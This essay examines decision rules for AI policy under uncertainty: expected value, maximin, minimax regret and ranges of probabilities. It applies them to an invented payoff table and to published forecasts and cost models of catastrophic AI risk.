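Many theorists think a rational government has to act on some value of *p*, whether or not it states one. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which sets out axioms for consistent preferences. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that people comparing two options should ignore any state in which both give the same result. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all the axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every outcome, then maximised expected utility. They need not calculate anything, but an observer could work out their probabilities from their choices.

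Savage's theorem requires only consistency. A government that acts on a *p* of 0.1% and one that acts on 90% can both satisfy every axiom, so the theorem is a reason for governments to assign a probability, but it doesn't help them find the right one.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle with bets on balls drawn from urns. One urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. When people can bet on red or on black to win $100, most choose red. When they can instead bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls would win. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black. But yellow wins either way in the second case, so the second choice suggests that they think black is more likely than red, and no single probability for black fits both choices.

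Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people kept to both choices even after they understood the conflict. They preferred known odds to unknown ones. Theorists still disagree about whether this preference is a mistake. If it is reasonable, a government might reasonably treat "nobody knows *p*" differently from "*p* is 10%", for instance by working with a range of probabilities. It would then need a rule other than maximising expected value.

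### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AI risk probabilities

A government that accepts Savage's argument still needs a source for its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that it should not use the published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. But if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, nobody would believe them without seeing their evidence. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

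One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as Knight's insurer does with buildings. Forecasters call such a set a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

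Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show how likely loss of control is.

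That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The best evidence in 2024 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) and experts on particular risks. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of argument.

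These medians fall on either side of the table's first threshold. A government that used 0.38% as *p* should choose resilience-first, and one that used 3% should hedge. Choosing wrongly between the two would not lose much expected value. A government that hedged when the true figure was 0.38% would lose about 7 points, and one that chose resilience-first when it was 3% would lose about 10.

A forecast of extinction differs from a forecast of fast takeoff, and it can stand in for *p* only if a fast takeoff that goes well is worth about as much as a slow one. The first column then covers every future without a catastrophe, and *p* becomes the probability of a fast takeoff multiplied by the probability that such a takeoff ends in catastrophe. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, would set *p* to 5%.

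### Why track records don't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them accurately, but G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many predictions it would take before F, the better forecaster, was 95% likely to have the better score.

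- F and G behave differently only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%.
- Even for those events, G's caution costs very little. With the logarithmic scoring rule, G loses something on the order of 0.01 points per event, and with the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, about 0.0001.
- Averaged over all events, the gap is therefore around 0.0001 points with the logarithmic rule and a millionth of a point with the Brier rule.
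- Luck makes scores vary much more than that. The variance is about 0.1 per event, so after *N* events the random error in the average is about √(0.1/*N*).

The random error shrinks below the gap only when *N* reaches about 100 million with the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion with the Brier rule.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 predictions would be enough under either rule, on the same assumptions. That is still far more than any tournament could require, so the conclusion still holds.

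The undetectable error matters for policy only if it changes the decision. With the table's payoffs, G's habit is harmless, because the government should choose resilience-first whether *p* is 1% or one in a million. A forecaster who never went below 3% would lead the government to hedge when it shouldn't, and the argument applies to that forecaster too. But the argument shows only that such overestimates could go unnoticed, not that AI forecasters make them.

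Narayanan and Kapoor offer other reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages high guesses, because a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are reasons for underestimation too, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for a legislature, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high.

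### Replies

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make forecasts about AI whether or not they use numbers. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor do so themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Readers interpret words like "negligible" differently, and using a number at least makes the disagreement visible.

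Hickman gives an example of two people who disagree about the probability of extinction. The optimist estimates it at one in a million and the pessimist at 10%. If AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, the optimist would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, and the pessimist only to 10.2%. The optimist's estimate rises by a much larger factor because they had given such an attack a 1% chance, while the pessimist had given it 80%. The optimist's numbers are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. This probably helps her case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the optimist had just said "very unlikely".

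Hickman also points to the war in Ukraine, which had no obvious reference class. By 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that careful judgement can beat punditry without a clear set of comparable past cases. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded each other many times and the forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering.

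A related reply is that refusing to state a probability still implies one. With the table's payoffs, resilience-first has the highest expected value only if *p* is below 1.5%. A government that chooses it while insisting that nobody can know *p* acts just like one that is confident *p* is tiny. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point about their advice. If the forecasts are worthless, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

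This reply is effective against anyone who treats inaction as neutral. But it doesn't give a government a number it can defend in public, which Narayanan and Kapoor think it needs before it limits people's freedom. Some choices also imply very little about *p*. A government that hedges is committed only to a *p* between 1.5% and 58%, so it can hedge without deciding which forecasters are right. This is quite close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation to adopt policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk.

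Hickman suggests judging forecasters partly by their shorter-term predictions about AI, some of which can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following period. Superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders expected it to be slightly faster.

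In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's estimates of extinction risk deserved weight, the superforecasters' did. That is harder to maintain now, but people who misjudge how fast AI improves may still be right about how dangerous it is. The same institute once brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Hickman, who used to work at the institute, attributes much of this disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview.

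### Forecasts in 2026

Much of the confusion about AI forecasts comes from mixing up when powerful AI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be once it does, and how likely a catastrophe is. The table requires a forecast of takeoff speed, or of the likelihood of catastrophe if that stands in for *p*.

Forecast timelines have shortened a lot, at least among people close to the technology. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Most of their simple extrapolations point to the second half of 2027, though one based on how much AI researchers say AI helps them points to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the speed-up they infer from METR's estimates. Digg reported the same month that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that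 what he calls "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028.

Broader panels expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and if so, expected it around 2050. The survey defined AGI strictly, since AGI had to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, and most panellists had to agree that it had done so. The panel may also have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but one model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

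A government cannot infer the speed of takeoff from these dates. AGI could arrive in 2027 and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2050 and become superintelligent within months. There are fewer forecasts of speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in early 2026 that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The November update cites a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can drive its own improvement through software alone. Both estimates depend on assumptions, so turning them into a value for *p* also requires judging how likely those assumptions are.

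Some prominent researchers are very pessimistic about catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He did not give a probability there. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives one in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. He says he isn't claiming precision, and that the figure reflects fundamental debates he doesn't expect anyone to resolve in time. His 50% is therefore more like the chance of drawing a given colour from Ellsberg's urn, where the mixture of balls is unknown, than the chance of heads in a coin toss.

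The panels give much lower figures. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The conditional forecasts below come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall forecasts come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also put a similar question to four leading AI models.

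| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

"Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts thought this would make a catastrophe about five times as likely over the longer periods, mainly because society would have less time to adapt, but they still thought it would probably not happen. The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention, since one model matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting benchmark in July. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to unprecedented ones applies here too. The models also disagreed, with forecasts for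 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

If we use these figures for *p*, most of the forecasts for 2100 support the hedge, and even the experts' 2% for slow progress is just above the threshold. The forecasts for 2030 support resilience-first. So a government has to decide what period its choice covers. If it can revisit the policy in 2030, the forecasts for 2030 look relevant. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that chooses resilience-first is partly choosing for the longer period.

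Although Irving calls for a pause, his 50% also supports the hedge, because the table's payoffs make a halt only slightly better than the hedge in a fast takeoff (−300 against −350). If a halt could limit the loss to −100, it would be the best choice at any *p* above about 22%, and Irving's figure would easily justify it. An advocate of a pause therefore needs to show that it would work much better than audits and reserve powers, and arguing for a higher probability of doom does not show this.

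Using any of these forecasts as *p* is also a problem because they already include the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to illustrate this. If astronomers were certain to spot and divert any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from an asteroid would be close to zero, but this would be a terrible reason to cancel the diversion programme. Similarly, an expert may say 5% because she expects strict regulation. A government that took the 5% as a reason to avoid strict regulation would make her forecast wrong. The formula requires an estimate of the risk under each policy, which most surveys don't collect.

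The probabilities also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but it defined catastrophe as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. These thresholds are too low for either probability to be used for an outcome with a payoff of −1000.

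### Putting a price on the risk

The invented payoffs don't show how much a real government should spend. The economist Charles Jones has used standard tools to work this out. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On this valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

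In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) does a similar calculation in lives, noting that mathematicians would save over eight million in expectation if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%. Such calculations can make even tiny reductions in risk look overwhelmingly important, which raises the suspicion of Pascal's mugging.

The $100,000 is what a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and no programme can promise that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model that allows for this. A typical person divides income between consumption and spending on safety. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. More spending reduces the chance that it does, with diminishing returns. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys just as much expected future life as it costs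 in present enjoyment. Jones's main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and only people now alive count.

The result is that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. Giving future people as much weight as a population the size of today's raises the best level to 29.5%. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he sees little reason to think this was the ideal amount.

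Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending in the model is zero once the initial risk falls below about 0.25%.

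Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that the ranges are guesses too, and they would have a point. When Jones let the initial risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. There is even less evidence about how much safety the money would buy. The model does show that caring about AI risk doesn't require special concern for distant generations, because even a purely selfish population could have good reason to spend a lot. But it supports spending on safety and has no direct bearing on bans.

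In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones considers whether to develop AI at all. He supposes that it would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-off risk of killing everyone. Unlike the baseline of the 2025 paper, his analysis also counts people born later. The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income is worth about as much as the last, the limit is 35%. If extra income loses value faster, as economists usually assume, the limit drops to 4.9%, or to 1.9% if the assumption is slightly stronger. Even infinite wealth would raise these last two limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because both assumptions put a ceiling on how much good consumption can do.

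If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits on acceptable extinction risk would rise from 4.9% and 1.9% to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, so people can sensibly accept some risk of extinction to gain them. Giving more weight to the future can also raise the limit. In one of Jones's cases, where AI brings both infinite wealth and longer lives, the limit rises above 90% because so many future people would also live longer.

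To derive these limits, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same risk in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and a government that agreed with them would accept less risk than his model allows.

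## Choosing by the worst outcome or by the largest regret

Jones's models, like all expected-value calculations, need a probability of catastrophe, but maximin and minimax regret do not. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in work that culminated in a 1950 book, and he thought it reasonable for people who have no probabilities to start from. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) traces minimax regret to a 1948 paper by the economist Jürg Niehans. Savage proposed it in a 1951 review of Wald's book, three years before he published his axioms for expected utility.

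Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of option *a* in state *s*, and *r*(*a*, *s*) its regret in that state. Maximin picks the option whose lowest payoff across states, min*ₛ* *u*(*a*, *s*), is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across states, max*ₛ* *r*(*a*, *s*), is lowest.

The first two columns of the invented table give these figures:

| Policy | Worst outcome | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
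| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience-first | −1000 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Hedged | −350 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict restriction | −300 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Maximin selects strict restriction because its worst outcome, −300, is less bad than the worst outcome of any other policy. Minimax regret selects the hedge, which never falls more than 50 points short of the best policy for the state that occurs. If *p* is 1%, maximising expected value selects resilience-first. Three governments could therefore agree on every payoff in the table and still adopt different policies because they use different decision rules.

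Both new rules can still lead to the same choices as assuming a definite probability. Every policy here does worst in a fast takeoff, so a government that uses maximin behaves as if a fast takeoff were certain. With only two options and two states, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value with *p* at 50%. For example, the hedge can fall 50 points short of the halt, and the halt can fall 70 points short of the hedge. Comparing those gaps directly gives both states equal weight. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar result. When a planner knows the value of the status quo but knows the value of a proposal only within a range, minimax regret has the same effect as assuming the midpoint of the range. A government that thinks a fast takeoff very unlikely therefore has reason to distrust both rules.

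### What maximin ignores

Maximin compares policies only by their worst outcomes. If the hedge scored 10,000 in a slow takeoff instead of 90, maximin would still pick the halt, giving up 9,980 points in that state to gain 50 in the other.

Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, explain that the rule treats nature as an adversary who always picks the worst state for whatever option the decision-maker chooses. That makes sense in a game against an opponent who wins what the other player loses. Nobody sets the speed of takeoff to spite a government, so maximin is a poor fit for that question. It fits better where there is a real opponent, such as a rival state looking for the weakest point in a country's defences. (The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only under special conditions, which matter for the precautionary principle.)

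Maximin also goes wrong when one state is terrible whatever anyone does, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Suppose we added a third column for a takeoff so fast that policy hardly matters, with payoffs of −4999 for resilience-first and −5000 for the other two policies. Maximin would now pick resilience-first because of that one point, even though resilience-first does 700 points worse than the halt in an ordinary fast takeoff. Minimax regret avoids this because no policy's regret in the new column is more than 1.

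Part of the appeal of minimax regret is that it takes missed gains into account, as a small example from Eisenhauer and colleagues shows. Two policies have equal payoffs if the best estimate of an unknown quantity is correct. Over the plausible range of that quantity, the first policy's payoff runs from about 6 to 69, and the second's only from 16 to 24. Maximin picks the second policy. Minimax regret picks the first, because it could yield at most 18 less than the second, while the second could yield 52 less than the first. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The advantage is modest, and random numbers have little in common with real policy problems.

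A bigger problem for maximin is that its choice depends on which states someone has listed. With the backfire column included, the worst outcomes become −1000 for resilience-first, −600 for the hedge and −1200 for the halt. Maximin switches from the halt to the hedge, and the halt now ranks last. This happens even though the government has only admitted that a backfire is possible and has learned nothing about how likely it is. Opponents of any policy can therefore make maximin reject it by describing a possible future in which it ends worse than its rivals ever do. Minimax regret still chooses the hedge in this case, because the hedge's largest regret rises only to 100, while each rival's is 700.

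Anyone who reasons from worst cases has to say which cases count. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does this for proposals to pace AI. A regulator wants to promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay to AI development of at most 12 months, but does not know how productive safety research will be. Gan counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

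Gan takes most of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. On these figures, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Even if a lab used all its computing power for safety research, this would take about 17 months at the expected productivity. Development may take at most 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected, no policy can keep both the risk and the delay within their limits.

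If the productivity of safety research is somewhat above that minimum, Gan has a policy that works. The lab first spends all its computing power on safety, then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed, only later. Its computing power quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and can put much of the rest into safety. In Gan's scenario, a version of this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured a lower limit for the productivity of safety research, and a regulator who won't assume one cannot guarantee that the policy will work.

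Other work on worst-case guarantees also favours limits short of a ban. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a developer who learns about a technology's dangers partly by using it and partly by waiting. They prove that an adaptive cap on how fast the developer may scale up the technology gives the best worst-case guarantee. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) instead arrives at a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota, and shows that without hard quotas the worst case can be unboundedly bad. In both models, the regulator compares whole schemes across many possible ways of learning, and a halt gives up what the developer could have learned from use.

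### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret depends less on far-fetched states, but it depends on which options are available. Suppose someone proposes a total shutdown of computing, which would close the world's data centres. It scores −500 in a slow takeoff, because modern economies rely on those data centres, and 0 in a fast one, because it stops the takeoff altogether. The regrets are now:

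| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience-first | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Hedged | 10 | 350 | 350 |
| Strict restriction | 80 | 300 | 300 |
| Total shutdown | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Adding the shutdown to the options changes the rule's choice from the hedge to the halt, even though the shutdown itself is not chosen. Before the proposal, the halt was the best available policy in a fast takeoff, so its largest regret came from a slow one. The shutdown scores 300 points more than the halt in a fast takeoff, which raises the regret of both the hedge and the halt there by 300 points. Both now have their largest regret in a fast takeoff, and the rule selects the halt because it scores 50 points more than the hedge there. The hedge's 70-point advantage in a slow takeoff no longer affects the choice.

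The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin both satisfy it. With these payoffs, maximin picks the halt whether or not the shutdown is an option.

This flaw matters in politics because advocates can propose extreme options. A campaigner who wants a halt could propose a shutdown without expecting anyone to adopt it. The shutdown would not need to work perfectly. If its payoff were −500 in a slow takeoff, any payoff between −270 and 300 in a fast one would make the halt win. Opponents of restriction could use the same tactic by proposing huge subsidies for open models, with payoffs of 1000 in a slow takeoff and −2000 in a fast one. Adding the subsidies to the original three policies would make resilience-first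 win, with a largest regret of 900, against 910 for the hedge, 980 for the halt and 1700 for the subsidies.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this is a general problem. If an option is the sole best one in at least one scenario, someone can always make it win under minimax regret by adding a specially designed option. In the two-column table, resilience-first and the halt meet this condition and the hedge does not, so the result is easiest to manipulate in favor of the two extremes.

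Defenders of the rule have several answers, and the economist Charles Manski gives the most direct one. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he denies that independence is a virtue in itself and asks how breaking it affects welfare. He points out that when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option dominates it. This is true but of little help to a government, because it rules out only dominated options, and none of the three policies in the table dominates another.

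Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that one cannot judge a decision rule by such conditions without looking at the context. A new option sometimes carries information. If the shutdown plan revealed a cheap way to detect secret data centres, a halt might work better than the government had thought, and the government should then raise the halt's payoff. In the example, however, every payoff of the original policies stays the same.

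A third answer is to replace independence with a weaker condition. The economist Jörg Stoye showed that minimax regret follows from a set of axioms, one of which says that adding an option cannot change the choice if some existing option is at least as good in every state, unless the new option is itself chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition. This keeps pointless proposals, like requiring reports that nobody reads, from changing a government's choice. A proposal that is best in one state and awful in another can still change it, and extreme options are usually like that.

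Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median option in each state instead of the best. With the table's figures, the hedge then stays in first place when one shutdown plan is added, but adding two identical shutdown plans shifts the median and puts strict restriction first. They also show that rules based on ordinary regret cannot in general avoid being affected by irrelevant options. Any such rule that is continuous, never rewards extra regret and ignores irrelevant options amounts to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities.

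The most practical defence is probably to settle the list of options first and include only policies the government would actually carry out. That would exclude the shutdown, but it would also make disagreement over which policies are realistic as important as the choice among them.

### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

British energy planners have used minimax regret for years under the name "least worst regret". National Grid, which operated the electricity system, had to tell the government each year how much generating capacity to secure for a winter several years ahead. With too little capacity, homes and businesses might lose power, and National Grid valued each megawatt-hour of lost supply at £17,000. Each extra megawatt of capacity cost £49,000 a year. The right amount depended on future demand, the weather and the growth of renewable energy, and planners did not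 want to assign probabilities to these.

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examined the 2015 recommendation for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid had considered 19 scenarios, and least worst regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Zachary found that two scenarios determined this figure. One assumed slow progress and low demand, the other a cold winter, and neither was among National Grid's five main scenarios. The planners could have changed the other 17 considerably without affecting the answer, provided that none became more extreme than those two. Zachary proves that two scenarios are always enough to determine the result when planners choose a single quantity and the cost curves are convex, as they were here.

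Planners who adopt the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities can therefore end up relying on an arbitrary choice of extreme scenarios. This did no harm here because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced, and giving all 19 equal probabilities would have led to almost the same figure, 48.0 gigawatts. Partly in response to this analysis, National Grid tested its 2017 recommendation more thoroughly, and it held up. But in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

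AI policy is a harder case. The electricity scenarios differed mostly in how much power people would need, and planners could compare them with decades of records. The AI scenarios range from a useful office technology to human extinction, and people disagree more about these extremes than about anything in between.

National Grid also used least worst regret to decide which projects to build on the transmission network. Anderson and Zachary give an invented example with three projects, in which the rule approves only project Y. If project Z, which was rejected, is withdrawn, the rule approves both X and Y. They warn that a rule like this is open to gaming when competing firms propose the projects. AI companies that help draft the options for their own regulation would have a similar opportunity.

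### Manski's defence of minimax regret

Manski's main practical argument against maximin is that it can make evidence useless. Savage had already called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that, in some cases, no amount of relevant experimentation would change what its user did. Manski shows that a doctor who uses maximin to choose between two treatments ignores the clinical trial data, whatever they are. With minimax regret, in common trial designs, the doctor does roughly what most people would do and picks the treatment with the better average result. Similarly, in the voting study mentioned earlier, a planner using maximin always keeps the status quo, however many people would benefit from the proposal, while a planner using minimax regret adopts the proposal if enough people would benefit.

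This is a serious point against maximin in AI policy, where both camps want better monitoring. On the two-column table, a government that used maximin would impose a halt unless the evidence ruled out a fast takeoff entirely. Minimax regret does no better if the government applies it directly to the table, since the hedge has the smallest maximum regret whatever *p* is. Manski makes the rule respond to evidence by applying it to whole plans of the form "if the data show this, do that" and judging each plan by its average result over repeated samples. That requires a model of how the data arise in each state, which statisticians have for clinical trials but nobody has for signs of an approaching takeoff.

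His other main argument is that the largest regret is worth knowing because it measures how much a decision could suffer from ignorance of the true state. An option with a small largest regret is close to the best in every state. The hedge's largest regret is 50, so no other policy on the list would have done more than 50 points better in any state. Ministers could defend the hedge in public on that basis without naming a probability. But Manski (2026) says in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that when no policy dominates, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

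Minimax regret can also favour splitting a decision. A health service that does not know which of two treatments is better could give each to part of the population, which limits the harm from choosing the worse one. If the policies in the table could be divided in the same way, a mix of two-thirds hedge and one-third halt would reduce the largest regret from 50 to about 33. But Manski's medical examples assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. That assumption does not hold for takeoff, because a single developer outside the halt could start one that affects everybody.

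Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, ask whether machines are on course to handle missing data better than humans when making predictions or choosing treatments. For instance, nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on the treatment she did not receive, and a larger sample doesn't help. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current kind of machine learning will overcome this problem, because the published research they found mostly assumes that data are missing at random. They do not ask how governments should prepare for superintelligence, and they do not recommend minimax regret for that purpose.

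Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not rank expected value, maximin or minimax regret as more intelligent than the others. They think intelligence shows in listing the possible states realistically. Someone who leaves out real possibilities will wrongly conclude that some options dominate others, and someone who ignores credible information will keep options that should be rejected. Both mistakes are easy to make with the table. A person who lists only a slow takeoff will conclude that resilience-first dominates every other option, and a person who lists only an ordinary fast takeoff will conclude the same about the halt.

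### Using a range of probabilities

Most people who say that nobody knows *p* would still accept some limits on it. They might agree that it lies between 0.4% and 12%. The lower figure is close to the superforecasters' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament, and the higher one is the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989. A decision-maker calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Chu and Halpern describe this as a hybrid of expected value and maximin.

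| Policy | Expected value at *p* = 0.4% | Expected value at *p* = 12% | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience-first | 95.6 | −32 | −32 |
| Hedged | 88.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Strict restriction | 18.7 | −18.4 | −18.4 |

Under this rule, the hedge is the best option by a wide margin. The rule also explains both of the popular choices that Ellsberg observed with his urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. The lowest possible chance of winning is one in three for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, so red is the better bet. The lowest chance is one in three for "red or yellow" and two in three for "black or yellow", so "black or yellow" is the better bet.

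In the table, every policy does worse as *p* rises, so the lowest expected value always comes from the top of the range. Whether the bottom is 0.4% or zero does not affect the result. The rule is therefore the same as maximising expected value at the highest probability the government accepts, with the same thresholds of 1.5% and 58%.

Decision theorists also have a version for regret, which picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. The largest expected regret is 84 for resilience-first, 14.8 for the hedge and 79.7 for the halt, so this version picks the hedge. It uses both ends of the range for *p*, because the halt looks worst when *p* is low.

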